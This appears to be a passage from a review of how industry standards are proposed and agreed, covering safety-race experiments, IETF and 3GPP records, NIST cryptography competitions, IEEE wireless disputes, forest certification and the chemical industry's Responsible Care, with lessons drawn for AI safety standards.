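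The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two companies shared it if they tied. A winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose safe more often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's tolerance for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. One possible reason for the lack of difference is that even the harshest treatment, the 90% maximum, left a strong incentive to choose unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race at that maximum, two companies that always choose safe earn 59 each. If one of them chooses unsafe once, it finishes ahead with a 10% chance of a setback, and its expected payoff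 rises to 99.

The rival's behaviour did predict unsafe choices. In an analysis of 338 participants, players who were level in the race and had just chosen safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe next if the rival had just chosen unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on the model specification. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they did not assign the rivals' moves or the players' positions at random. The results justify a further test, perhaps of whether a visible commitment by one company makes its rival more willing to hold back.

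Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Google Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves differed from people's.

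Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The larger models in the comparison did not take the full test, so this result is little evidence about them. A more general problem is that the models' choices depended heavily on instructions. Telling a model to be bold instead of cautious raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Simulated companies can help to find flaws in an experiment's design, but they cannot replace human subjects, let alone developers.

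### From subjects to developers

The experimenters set the costs, group sizes and voting rules, so they could change one at a time and observe the effect. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that a higher cost of running reduced the number of candidates in Mexico City. The size of the reduction is a much poorer guide to how much costs deter developers from proposing standards, because a student who went bankrupt had lost about $13, whereas a large developer could pay for several failed drafts with little effect on its finances.

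Experience may matter as much as money. Students at the outer positions gradually ran less often over the 30 elections. A developer might propose only a few standards in a decade, so its experience is closer to that of a student in the first rounds. But its policy team can spend months on the kind of decision that students made on the spot.

Most of these experiments also don't capture how long standards work takes. An Amsterdam session lasted about two hours, while an ISO project can run for three years, during which staff leave and the technology changes. None tests how long rival sponsors hold out in a committee.

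Enforcement was also perfect in the Amsterdam organisations, because members could not break their promise. Developers may doubt that their rivals will comply, and an agreement between competitors can bring legal risk under antitrust law. Both should make developers more reluctant to join than the students were. Reputation could make them more willing, because a developer that refuses to sign may have to explain itself to customers and governments, while the students had no such audience.

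The largest gap is that in most of these experiments the researchers wrote the rules, and subjects could only take part or stay out. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) asked students to design their own rules for a public goods game, but paid them according to how well other students did under those rules. A developer's standard, however, applies to the developer itself as well as its competitors. A closer test would let subjects write rules that bind themselves and their rivals, or work on improving someone else's rules.

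## Records of proposals in internet and mobile standards bodies

The IETF maintains the protocols behind the internet, and the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks. In both bodies, engineers write standards for their own companies and their rivals. Economists have used the bodies' records to study who proposes standards, who supports them and how long agreement takes. Most of the standards in these records are compatibility standards, which firms have more reason to adopt than safety standards.

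### Open submission, few successful sponsors

Anyone can send the IETF a proposal, called an Internet Draft, without going through a national delegation. Committees called working groups develop the standards. A steering group must approve each new working group, partly to prevent forum shopping. A draft lapses after six months unless its authors revise it. To become a standard, a draft first needs "rough consensus" in its working group, which the group's chair judges. The steering group must then approve it after a call for comments from the whole IETF. Authors can also submit individual drafts outside the working groups. The IETF may publish these, but not as standards.

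Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, studied the drafts from 1993 to 2003. In his 2010 manuscript, he counts 3,521 drafts submitted to working groups. The main sample consists of the 2,601 that were revised at least once. The median working group considered seven drafts and published one standard and one document that was not a standard. The largest group, on internet security, considered 123 drafts. Of the 249 groups, 25 published nothing.

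Simcoe remarks that large standards committees often consist of a few coalitions of roughly equal strength, so seven drafts may come from far fewer than seven coalitions. This pattern fits landscape theory better than Economides and Skrzypacz's model, but Simcoe's remark is a general observation, and he didn't measure the coalitions.

Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, counted IETF drafts with two to five authors from 2000 to 2003. The IETF published 6.9% of the 3,719 individual drafts and 46.8% of the 1,326 working-group drafts. Individual drafts made up 74% of submissions but only about 29% of publications. In 57% of the individual drafts, none of the authors had published with the IETF before, compared with 23% of the working-group drafts. Open submission brought in many newcomers, but most working-group drafts, which were far more likely to be published, had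 at least one experienced author.

These figures describe authors and drafts, but calculating an effective number of corporate sponsors would require each company's share. Simcoe reports that the private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001. If companies and everyone else count as two groups, the effective number of groups fell from 2 to about 1.5. Counting rivals as one group can make this number badly misleading. The fall didn't bring agreement any closer, because the companies were competing with one another. For example, one working group on instant messaging received proposals from both Microsoft and AOL while the two were fighting over the same issue in the market.

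### Commercial stakes and slower agreement

The average IETF standard in Simcoe's sample took 774 days from first submission to final revision, and the wait grew over the period. Simcoe tested whether commercial conflict was responsible. In his bargaining model, some delay is useful because drafts improve with time, but sponsors hold out too long when each would gain a lot from its own design and lose a lot by conceding.

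He measured commercial stakes as the percentage of email domains on a working group's mailing list, in the year before a draft arrived, that belonged to private companies. Commercial groups might be slower because they worked on harder problems, so he also compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that the IETF publishes. These go through the same review, often in the same working group, but carry no endorsement, so firms have little reason to fight over them. Complex technology or an overworked chair should delay both kinds of document, whereas a conflict over whose design wins should delay only the standards.

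The gap in deliberation time between the two kinds of proposal widened by 7.8 days for every percentage point of private participation. Since private participation rose by about 30 points, Simcoe attributes roughly eight months of extra deliberation to it, though the estimate varies with the method.

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| All published drafts | 7.8 | 234 |
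| Standards and other documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Drafts within the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
| Allowing for drafts that switch from one kind to the other | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards only, without the other documents | 4.2 | 126 |

The fourth comparison deals with sponsors who avoid a dispute by giving up on making their proposal a standard. One proposal for finding computers on a local network went through 48 revisions as a potential standard before the IETF published it as an informational document. Simcoe used words such as "must" and "required" in the first version of each draft to infer whether it was originally meant to be a standard or an informational document. The resulting estimate is larger but less precise, and he couldn't reject the simpler method.

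The main estimate also depends on why the comparison documents got faster. With each additional point of private participation, standards took about 4.5 days longer and the comparison documents about 3.3 days less, so more than two-fifths of the 7.8-day gap comes from the comparison documents speeding up. If standards would have sped up equally without conflict, eight months is the right figure. If something specific to the comparison documents sped them up, the delay is closer to four months. Commercial groups might also have needed more precise standards, which take longer to write even when everyone agrees. Simcoe controls for the size and complexity of drafts, but these measures can miss differences in precision.

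The effect was strongest for protocols close to the user's applications, where companies were introducing new products. It was weaker for the basic protocols, many of which the IETF had settled before companies joined in large numbers. Estimates for the six technical areas ranged from about one day less to nearly 12 days more per percentage point. A committee on AI testing might likewise agree sooner if it started before developers had organized products and staff around their own methods, though it would also know less then about which tests work.

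Drafts with an author from a university or non-profit organisation were delayed about five months longer when proposed as standards. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to bargain with, because a large company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, while an academic usually works on only one or two. Within the same working group, the difference fell to 92 days and was no longer statistically significant, so the delay may partly reflect the subjects academics chose. If Simcoe's explanation is right, outside researchers who sponsor an AI safety standard may need to partner with a developer even when their draft is technically better.

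### How far a known name helps

The IETF emailed its participants an announcement of every new draft. From 1999, busy clerical staff sometimes replaced some of the authors' names in these emails with "et al.", especially in the rush before meetings. Readers could still easily find the names on the draft's front page. Simcoe and Waguespack used these omissions to separate the effect of seeing a well-known name from the effect of the author's ability.

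The researchers counted authors as well known if they had ever chaired a working group. The publication rates below are for individual drafts and come from the coefficients of the researchers' simplest model.

| Authors | Names shown | Names hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one working-group chair | 15.5% | 3.9% | 11.6 points |
| No working-group chair | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5.0 points |

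Drafts without a chair also did worse when names were missing, probably because many had arrived just before a meeting, when authors were hurried and readers had too much to read. These drafts lost 5 points, while chairs' drafts lost 11.6. The difference of 6.6 points is the effect of hiding a well-known name, and it makes up about two-thirds of a chair's total advantage of 10 points. The version published in 2011, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts the share at up to three-quarters.

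The design is clever, but the sample is small. Only 127 individual drafts had a chair whose name was hidden, and 3.9% of them, or about five, were published. If names had no effect, about 13 would have been published, so the main estimate rests on a difference of roughly eight publications. When Simcoe and Waguespack added the authors' earlier publications to the model, hiding a chair's name no longer made a difference, but hiding the name of someone with many publications still did. Readers may have responded more to a record of good work than to rank.

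Authors' names had no measurable effect on working-group drafts. Working groups often commission these drafts, so their members will read them whoever wrote them. An individual draft competes for attention with about 80 new or revised drafts a week, which average 23 pages each and total more than 1,800 pages. When a chair's name was hidden, fewer mailing lists discussed the draft. Replies also seemed to fall, but not by a statistically significant amount. A well-known name apparently helps mainly by getting a draft read.

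Favouritism is another possible explanation. If reviewers had held chairs to a lower standard, the weakest of the chairs' published drafts should have been worse than the weakest of other people's, and later authors should have cited the chairs' work less. Later IETF documents cited the chairs' work more, although IETF members might cite prominent colleagues out of deference. Patents showed no clear difference, and the evidence from academic articles was inconclusive. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that names were a useful guide to quality.

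Chairs were involved in 26% of individual drafts but, by a calculation from the same model, in about half of those that the IETF published.

The effect probably matters little among frontier developers, because a safety committee would read a draft from any of them. It could matter a lot in an open call that drew hundreds of drafts from start-ups, universities and campaign groups. A committee could reduce the effect by assigning a reader to each draft, or by commissioning drafts as the IETF's working groups do.

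### When sponsors give up

The IETF rarely rejects a draft formally, and authors can keep revising for as long as they like, so in most cases they decide when to stop. Of the 3,521 working-group drafts that Simcoe counted, 920 were never revised, and the IETF published only 79 of those. Authors therefore abandoned about a quarter of all the drafts after a single version. Among drafts that were revised but then expired unpublished, the last revision came on average 487 days, or about 16 months, after the first submission.

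In *Learning When to Quit*, Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2025) used IETF data to estimate how proposal authors decide whether to continue or quit a project. In their model, authors don't know at the start whether the project will become a standard, and they base the decision on what they learn along the way.

A simplified example, not taken from their paper, shows how learning leads to quitting. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that a committee could ever accept its draft. An acceptable draft has a 30% chance of success in each round of revision, and an unacceptable one has none. Each round costs 1, and success is worth 10. The first round is worth the money because its expected return is 0.5 × 0.3 × 10, or 1.5. If it fails, the chance that the draft is acceptable drops to

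0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 41%.

The expected return from a second round is then 1.24, still more than the cost. After a second failure the chance drops to 33% and the expected return to 0.99, so the developer quits. Quitting is sensible given what it knows, but 49% of acceptable drafts would fail twice and so never become standards.

Someone who wanted more standards could pay part of the cost of each round or offer a prize for success. In the example, either a grant of 0.2 per round or a prize of 2.5 would persuade the developer to try a third time. The grant would cost an average of 0.52 per draft and the prize 0.82, because more of the prize money goes to successes in early rounds, which the developer would have tried anyway.

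Ganglmair and colleagues used their estimated model to simulate a research subsidy and a publication prize. The subsidy had the larger effect on research output, but which policy was better overall depended on how much other people benefited from the research. These results depend on the model's account of how authors learn and respond to money, which is hard to check without trying the policies. For AI safety standards, the comparison suggests that a funder should consider paying for drafting staff and test runs as well as rewarding finished standards. A subsidy does less good if sponsors use it to prolong a contest between two acceptable drafts.

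### Partners and influence in mobile standards

People submit IETF drafts in their own names, but researchers studying 3GPP treat companies as the contributors, which makes it easier to study how companies work together. In *Competing Through Cooperation*, Leiponen (2008) examined the role of committees, private alliances and outside consortia in the competition to influence mobile standards. In her panel data, which follow firms over time, firms that took part in outside technical consortia contributed significantly more to new 3GPP specifications. She also found that once a firm became central in the committees, it could gain further influence through change requests, which are proposals to amend a specification.

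Counting new specifications and change requests together can understate concentration. Suppose three firms sponsor ten new specifications, with shares of 60%, 20% and 20%. The effective number of sponsors is about 2.3. If each firm also submits 30 change requests, the shares of all 100 documents are 36%, 32% and 32%, and the effective number rises to almost 3. The three firms then look almost equally influential, although one of them started most of the work. A ranking of companies by total contributions can therefore hide which firm sets the agenda, and a firm can also raise its rank by splitting one amendment into several.

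It is harder to establish whether consortia cause the extra contributions. Following the same firms over time can remove the effect of lasting differences, such as a company's size or nationality. But a company's decision to enter the mobile business may lead it to join consortia and start submitting specifications in the same year, which would make it look as if the consortia had made it more active. A better test would use something that changed a firm's access to consortia without changing its interest in the standard, such as the closure of a consortium for unrelated reasons.

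Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, studied which firms support whose work at a mobile standards body. New specifications there come from small committees, each started by one firm. Connections between organisations influenced which committees other firms supported, and firms were more likely to support a committee if the firm that started it was technologically distant from them. Bar and Leiponen explain that firms use committees to improve their position in the network of cooperating companies.

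Landscape theory would also predict that firms avoid their closest rivals, but firms with different technologies can be either partners or rivals. A chip designer and an antenna maker may need each other's products, which makes them natural partners, while two phone makers with different patents may compete for every customer. The result shows that firms look beyond others with similar technology when they choose whom to support, but not whether they choose makers of complementary products or rivals who approach the same market differently. Among AI developers, the same distinction would separate a developer that backs a cloud provider's draft on securing models from one that backs a draft from a direct competitor with a different approach to safety.

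Consortia may also influence what their members invent. Delcamp and Leiponen (2012), in *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia*, combined the membership lists of 32 wireless consortia from 2000 to 2005 with citations in patents essential to UMTS, a third-generation mobile standard. A patent is essential if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention it covers. Firms that met in technical consortia were significantly more likely to cite each other's patents in later essential patents. This suggests that members built on one another's work, but firms with related research would be likely to join the same consortia and cite each other anyway.

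The number of consortia also limits how much such data can show. A consortium with 30 members creates 435 pairs of connected firms, so 32 consortia can yield thousands of pairs, but these are not independent evidence because a single event in one large consortium could affect hundreds of them. And a citation shows that an earlier invention was relevant, but not that membership helped a firm's proposal win.

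Together, the studies suggest that firms active in outside consortia also tend to be more active and better connected in the formal body. An AI developer that joins an industry forum may therefore be preparing to sponsor a standard elsewhere, and a count of proposals in the formal body alone would leave out that earlier work.

### Proposals nobody submits

Archives of submissions contain only the drafts that sponsors thought worth submitting. If companies expect a fight and don't write a draft, Simcoe has no delay to measure. His estimates could therefore understate how much conflict hinders standard-setting, particularly in the most contentious fields.

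The same problem affects the study of names. Suppose authors judge their chances from the publication rates for individual drafts, which are 15.5% when a chair is an author and 5.5% otherwise. A chair would write a draft if success were worth at least 6.5 times the effort, while other authors would need it to be worth 18 times the effort. Many newcomers with sound ideas might therefore never submit anything, and the measured effect of a name would not include them. But part of the difference between the rates reflects the quality of the drafts, so some of those who did not submit would have been right not to.

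Private agreements hide proposals as well. If three companies agree on one text in a consortium before taking it to 3GPP, the formal record shows one proposal and no conflict. The record would look the same for a sponsor in Bonatti and Rantakari's model that compromises before submitting. Interviews, early drafts and consortium minutes could reveal the earlier disagreement.

### What patent income changes

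Mobile communications companies can earn licence fees from patents that are essential to a standard, so a company with a promising patent has a reason to propose a standard that uses it and to defend that proposal for years. AI safety standards usually describe tests, safeguards or reports, and there is little sign that developers expect to charge one another for using them. Developers are more likely to benefit from a head start, lower compliance costs than their rivals or a better reputation with regulators.

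This difference probably affects the number of proposals more than the time it takes to agree. In the citizen-candidate model, a contest with three or more drafts requires a private gain at least three times the cost of drafting. Licence fees could easily provide that gain, but a reputation for responsibility might not, so a safety committee may attract fewer sponsors than a mobile committee with the same number of members.

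Delay depends less clearly on patents. Simcoe also measured the patent holdings of the firms with drafts before each working group. In his main comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in those holdings added only about 20 days, which wasn't statistically significant, while private participation had a large effect. When he looked at standards alone, larger patent holdings were associated with longer delays. The measure is crude because it covers a firm's whole portfolio, weighted by its similarity to other IETF participants' patents, and a single standard may depend on only a few patents. Even so, the IETF results give some reason to expect slow agreement on AI safety standards even when no patent income is at stake, since a developer whose tests and safeguards already follow one method would have to pay to change them if a rival's method became the standard.

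## Case histories of rival standards in other industries

Histories of individual standards give more detail on why one contest ended in a merger and another in a split than the IETF and 3GPP archives, which hold thousands of drafts but rarely record the reasons. The way a standard is chosen varies by industry. In cryptography, a government agency makes the final choice. In wireless networking the sponsors' own engineers vote, in forestry timber buyers decide, and in the chemical industry a single trade association wrote the only standard.

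### Competitions with a neutral judge

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes encryption methods for federal agencies, and software makers around the world tend to adopt them too. Since 1997 NIST has picked several of these methods through competitions that anyone can enter. Entrants and other researchers spend years trying to break the submitted designs, and NIST decides which ones go on to the next round.

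NIST's first competition produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The next produced SHA-3, a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint. NIST then looked for methods that would withstand attacks by a quantum computer. In 2022 it announced another call, this time for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it.

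| Competition | Submitted | Accepted | Later rounds | Merged candidates | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 1997–2000 | 21 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| SHA-3, 2007–2012 | 64 | 51 | 14, then 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Post-quantum, from 2016 | 82 | 69 | 26, then 7 finalists and 8 alternates | 5 | 5 |
| Additional signatures, from 2022 | 50 | 40 | 14, then 9 | 1 | Undecided |

In the post-quantum competition, 11 submissions merged into five candidates. For example, LAKE, LOCKER and Ouroboros-R became ROLLO.

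NIST called for more digital signature schemes soon after choosing three in 2022. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) explains that NIST had no other signature schemes left under consideration. Two of the three chosen schemes relied on the same kind of mathematics, structured lattices, so a single discovery might weaken both. NIST therefore asked for schemes built on something else. Any new lattice scheme had to offer at least one large performance advantage over both of the chosen lattice schemes, and any other scheme had to offer one over the third, SPHINCS+.

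Ten of the 50 submissions to NIST failed the first check, which covered only whether each package included working code, test values, a written specification and statements about intellectual property. NIST cut the field to 14 in October 2024 and to nine in May 2026, according to Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026). The only merged candidate, Mirath, which combined MIRA and MiRitH, reached the second round but not the third. The third round should last about two years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026), and ExecutiveGov reports that NIST plans a conference on the candidates in 2027. A final choice before 2028 therefore looks unlikely.

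The 40 accepted candidates were based on far fewer than 40 distinct ideas. NIST sorted 35 of them into six families by the mathematics they used and put the other five in a miscellaneous group. If all seven groups count as camps, each weighted by its share of the candidates, the effective number of camps fell from 5.8 in the first round to 4.1 among the 14 survivors and 3.5 among the last nine, four of which belong to one family.

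Entering a design takes a team months of work, and most teams lose. Academic credit helps explain why they enter anyway, because a team can publish its design and its attacks on rival designs even if it loses. Suppose a team has a one-in-ten chance of winning. If winning were the only reward, it would have to be worth ten times the effort of entering. If papers and reputation made up for 80% of that effort, win or lose, winning would need to be worth only twice the effort.

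Free licensing reduces what a sponsor loses when a rival's standard wins. NIST required the AES winner to be royalty-free worldwide, so a company whose cipher lost didn't have to pay to use the winner. In the waiting game, this would give each sponsor less reason to hold out. NIST's call for signature schemes lists licensing terms among the factors that could help or hinder adoption. Sponsors who want patent income have less reason to enter on these terms, but academics lose little.

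When a neutral judge picks the standard, a sponsor also gains nothing by refusing to concede and needs no allies. Two Belgian cryptographers designed the AES winner, which beat a finalist from IBM. An open competition attracts some weak designs, as choosing a winner at random would, but a weak entry is unlikely to win because other entrants earn credit for breaking it.

Teams of researchers sponsored most of these designs. In the signature contest, the number of proposals fell from 50 to nine, nearly all through NIST's decisions, and the merger removed only one.

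### Two wireless committees under similar rules

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) lets participants choose between rival proposals. In its 802 committee, which writes the Wi-Fi standards, individual engineers vote, and a proposal needs 75% of the votes to become the basis of a standard. Network Computing's *UWB Derails But Wi-Fi Stays On Track* (2006) reported that at a meeting in Hawaii in January 2006, the ultra-wideband (UWB) group gave up on a standard, while the Wi-Fi group unanimously adopted a joint proposal.

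The group that gave up, 802.15.3a, had set out to standardise ultra-wideband, a way of sending data very fast across a room using faint signals spread over a wide range of frequencies. It called for proposals in late 2002. Its selection process eliminated nearly two dozen specifications, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ultrawide Gap on Ultrawideband*. Some of the losers joined a surviving camp. A later update to IEEE's *Task Group 3a Call For Intent and Proposals (CFI/CFP)* (2002) records that Oki Electric and Japan's Communications Research Laboratory each lost in July 2003, combined their proposals, lost again in September and then joined one of the two remaining merged proposals.

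The group behind one of these proposals, led by Intel, became the WiMedia Alliance, and the group behind the other, led by Motorola, became the UWB Forum. Malakooty (2006), in *Ultra Wideband Technology and the Struggle to Adopt a Standard*, gives WiMedia roughly 150 members and the UWB Forum just over 100. Four companies belonged to both. One of them said it expected both standards to reach the market, and another wanted access to the technical details of each.

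In November 2003 Intel's proposal won 58% of the vote, short of the 75% needed for confirmation. Under the group's rules, a proposal that twice failed to win confirmation had to face its defeated rival again. Intel's proposal triggered this rule in May 2004, according to IEEE (2004). In July Motorola's rival proposal won the rematch by 74 votes to 73, with five abstentions (IEEE 2004 roll call), but it also failed to win confirmation. If the same 147 people had voted on confirmation, it would have needed 111 votes, including those of just over half of its opponents.

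As a compromise, a company called PulseLink proposed a common signalling mode that would have let devices from the two camps communicate. The UWB Forum supported it, but Intel's camp refused. A vote split evenly, and the group dropped the idea. Heile (2006), who chaired the parent working group, wrote in *withdrawal of the 802.15.3a PAR* that one alliance was willing to move forward with a joint proposal, but the other was not and had enough votes to block progress. He didn't name the alliances, though Malakooty's account suggests that Intel's was the unwilling one.

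Each person had a vote, so companies on both sides could gain votes by sending more people instead of persuading anyone. WiMedia accused the UWB Forum of hiring consultants for this purpose. In November 2004 the IEEE informally suggested one vote per company, but members showed little interest, perhaps because the existing rule benefited the large companies that could afford to send many people.

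Intel's camp could also seek approval outside the IEEE. In August 2005 it persuaded ECMA, a European standards association, to adopt its technology, and the camp's members expected ECMA to speed the technology into ISO, eWeek reported. This forum shopping, which Lerner and Tirole describe, made a concession at the IEEE less valuable. Five months later, 94.7% of the task group voted to disband. After nearly three years of agreeing on very little, the two alliances issued a joint statement in favour of letting the market choose.

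Accounts differ on why the ultra-wideband standards effort failed. Microwave Journal's *UWB Standardization Collapses Conflict Moves to the Market* attributed the failure to intellectual property. Heile said that ultra-wideband also faced large regulatory hurdles, but that these had not affected the decision. Four years later, CommLawBlog's *FCC Wraps Up Ultra Long Ultra Wideband Proceeding* (2010) blamed fighting among manufacturers and found no fault with the technology. Elimination votes and mergers had reduced more than 20 initial proposals to two, each sponsored by a large industry alliance, and the rules provided no way to choose between them if a quarter of the voters objected.

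The other group, 802.11n, was writing a faster version of Wi-Fi. Shortly before the deadline, its list of expected proposals included 22 complete and 39 partial ones, according to InternetNews' *802.11n*. Only four complete proposals arrived. The rules required partial proposals to join a complete one, so companies had good reason to find partners before submitting. The table tracks the competing proposals mainly through the meeting reports in IEEE (2009).

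| Date | Proposals in contention | What changed the number |
|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | 62 letters of intent | Call for proposals |
| August 2004 | 32, of which 4 were complete | Many sponsors submitted nothing of their own |
| November 2004 | 4 | Partial proposals had to join complete ones |
| January 2005 | 2 | One sponsor withdrew and a vote eliminated another proposal |
| March 2005 | 1 | A vote eliminated the runner-up |
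| May 2005 | 3 | A second failed confirmation brought back the last three |
| January 2006 | 1 | The three groups accepted a joint proposal |

In November 2004, members could mark as many of the four proposals as they thought worth considering, and the approval rates were 74%, 65%, 57% and 47%. The average voter approved 2.4 proposals, which suggests that many members could have accepted more than one outcome. Qualcomm then withdrew its proposal and backed the leading one, TGn Sync, because the two had similar features. Mitsubishi also left a smaller camp to join TGn Sync, according to IEEE (2005).

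By March 2005, however, the group looked as divided as the ultra-wideband one. TGn Sync beat its last rival, WWiSE, by 181 votes to 140, according to Converge Digest's *IEEE 802.11n Task Group Favors TGn Sync Proposal*. To reach the required 75%, it needed to win over 60 of those 140 opponents, or 43%. Intel's ultra-wideband proposal, at 58%, had needed to win over 40% of its opponents. Both groups had the same 75% rule, so neither the rule nor the balance of votes can explain why only one group reached agreement.

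How much the rival technologies differed is a better explanation. All the main 802.11n proposals used several antennas at once, wider channels and similar ways of packing data together, and differed mostly in implementation. In ultra-wideband, a researcher at Mitsubishi told IEEE Spectrum that the two proposals were so far apart that one or the other would have to win. A device with both radios would have cost too much. In the waiting game, the losers in 802.11n could expect to keep much of their work, while a losing ultra-wideband camp would have had to start again.

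Chip makers from the rival 802.11n camps also bargained outside the committee. Intel and Broadcom, which had backed opposing proposals, helped to start the Enhanced Wireless Consortium in 2005 and wrote a specification that borrowed from both. Their threat to leave the IEEE was limited because they still needed 75% of its group to accept the specification, and because the Wi-Fi Alliance, which owned the brand used to sell the products, refused to take part in the consortium's efforts outside the IEEE. Companies disagreed about whether the consortium had helped. The head of Airgo Networks accused it of trying to bypass the process, while the technology chief of Atheros, a member, said work on the joint draft had sped up only after the consortium appeared.

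To win votes, the sponsors of the compromise added optional features that few members wanted, and the joint proposal ended up with more optional features than either leading proposal had contained. The task group adopted it unanimously, but the resulting draft failed its first ballot in the wider working group, and reviewers sent in 6,700 editorial comments alone. In March 2009, more than three years after the proposals had been reduced to one, the group was still preparing a ninth draft, and much of the earlier disagreement had continued as disputes over the draft's text.

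### A strict forest standard and its rival

Governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio summit in 1992. The next year, environmental groups, timber companies and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies that wood comes from responsibly managed forests. The FSC later divided its members into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes, so forest owners had to follow rules they did not control. Many European owners had small family forests and saw the audits and paperwork as too costly for the little timber they sold.

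In 1999 associations of forest owners in several European countries launched the Pan European Forest Certification scheme, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). It endorses national schemes that meet its requirements. It later endorsed the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the American forest industry had begun in the 1990s.

Demand for a strict label can create a milder one. Suppose retailers want certified timber and will accept any recognised label, which makes a certificate worth 5 a hectare to an owner. Meeting the strict standard costs a typical owner 8 a hectare, so that owner stays out. A milder standard that costs 2 leaves the owner 3 a hectare better off. For associations whose members own a million hectares, the gain is 3 million, enough to pay for a new standards body. Without the retailers' demand, owners could have ignored the FSC.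 The rival therefore owed its market partly to the FSC's success in persuading buyers to ask for certificates.

The milder label can also draw owners away from the strict one. An owner who could meet the strict standard at a cost of 4 would gain 1 from it, but would gain 3 from the milder label if that still cost 2. Suppose the strict standard first covers 30 hectares and prevents harm worth 10 on each, or 300 in total. After the milder label appears, 10 hectares stay with the strict standard and 60 join the milder one, which prevents harm worth 3 on each. The certified area rises from 30 hectares to 70, but the harm prevented falls to 280. If 15 hectares had stayed instead of 10, the total would have risen to 330. Growth in certified area is therefore weak evidence of whether competition between the labels has helped forests.

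The two sets of rules have moved closer in some respects. PEFC added requirements on workers' rights and indigenous peoples and excluded genetically modified trees, all of which the FSC's rules already covered. The FSC simplified its procedures for small forests and allowed labels on products that mix certified wood with other wood from controlled sources. Control of the two bodies has changed less. Environmental groups still hold a third of the votes in the FSC, while PEFC relies on national schemes that forest owners have usually led. Rivalry may not have caused the rule changes, since both bodies also faced campaigners and new laws, and closer rules don't establish that forests under the two labels have become alike.

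Many owners now hold both certificates, which removes much of the pressure to settle on one standard. A maker choosing between two ultra-wideband radios could hardly have adopted both. The field has two main sponsors, even though PEFC endorses dozens of national schemes. If PEFC has about two-thirds of the certified area and the FSC one-third, the effective number of camps is 1.8. The second camp formed because owners were dissatisfied, and nothing since has forced the field back to one.

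### Chemical safety after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and the share with an unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. King and Lenox's 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, reports that people did not distinguish one company from another, except near the plants.

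The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care and made adoption a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. They accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters from pollution and plant safety to relations with neighbours. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public regards as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

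The codes specified what companies had to manage but set no targets for results. A member had to keep reducing waste, for example, but chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a membership but had not expelled any company for failing to meet the requirements.

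King and Lenox used the programme to test two predictions. The first was that members would behave better even without penalties, because of shame in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and shared know-how. The second was that companies would exploit the programme. Polluters might join to hide among cleaner firms (adverse selection), and members might adopt the codes only on paper to save effort (moral hazard). A large company like Du Pont might join because it has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it might benefit from improving it even if others free-ride.

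The study compared members with non-members and then examined whether the programme had changed members' behaviour. The results supported the second prediction. Members had worse environmental performance than non-members and were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly, as King recalls in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. Dirtier companies may simply have joined because they had more need of a better reputation. The slower improvement is harder for the programme's defenders to explain, because a company with more waste often has cheaper ways to reduce it.

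Even so, this comparison can't fully separate the effect of joining from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. Suppose members cut emissions by 4% a year and non-members by 6%. The programme still helped members if they would have cut only 3% without it, but it slowed them if they would have cut 5%. King and Lenox's result does rule out the claim that membership identified the fastest-improving companies, which the public might reasonably have assumed. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

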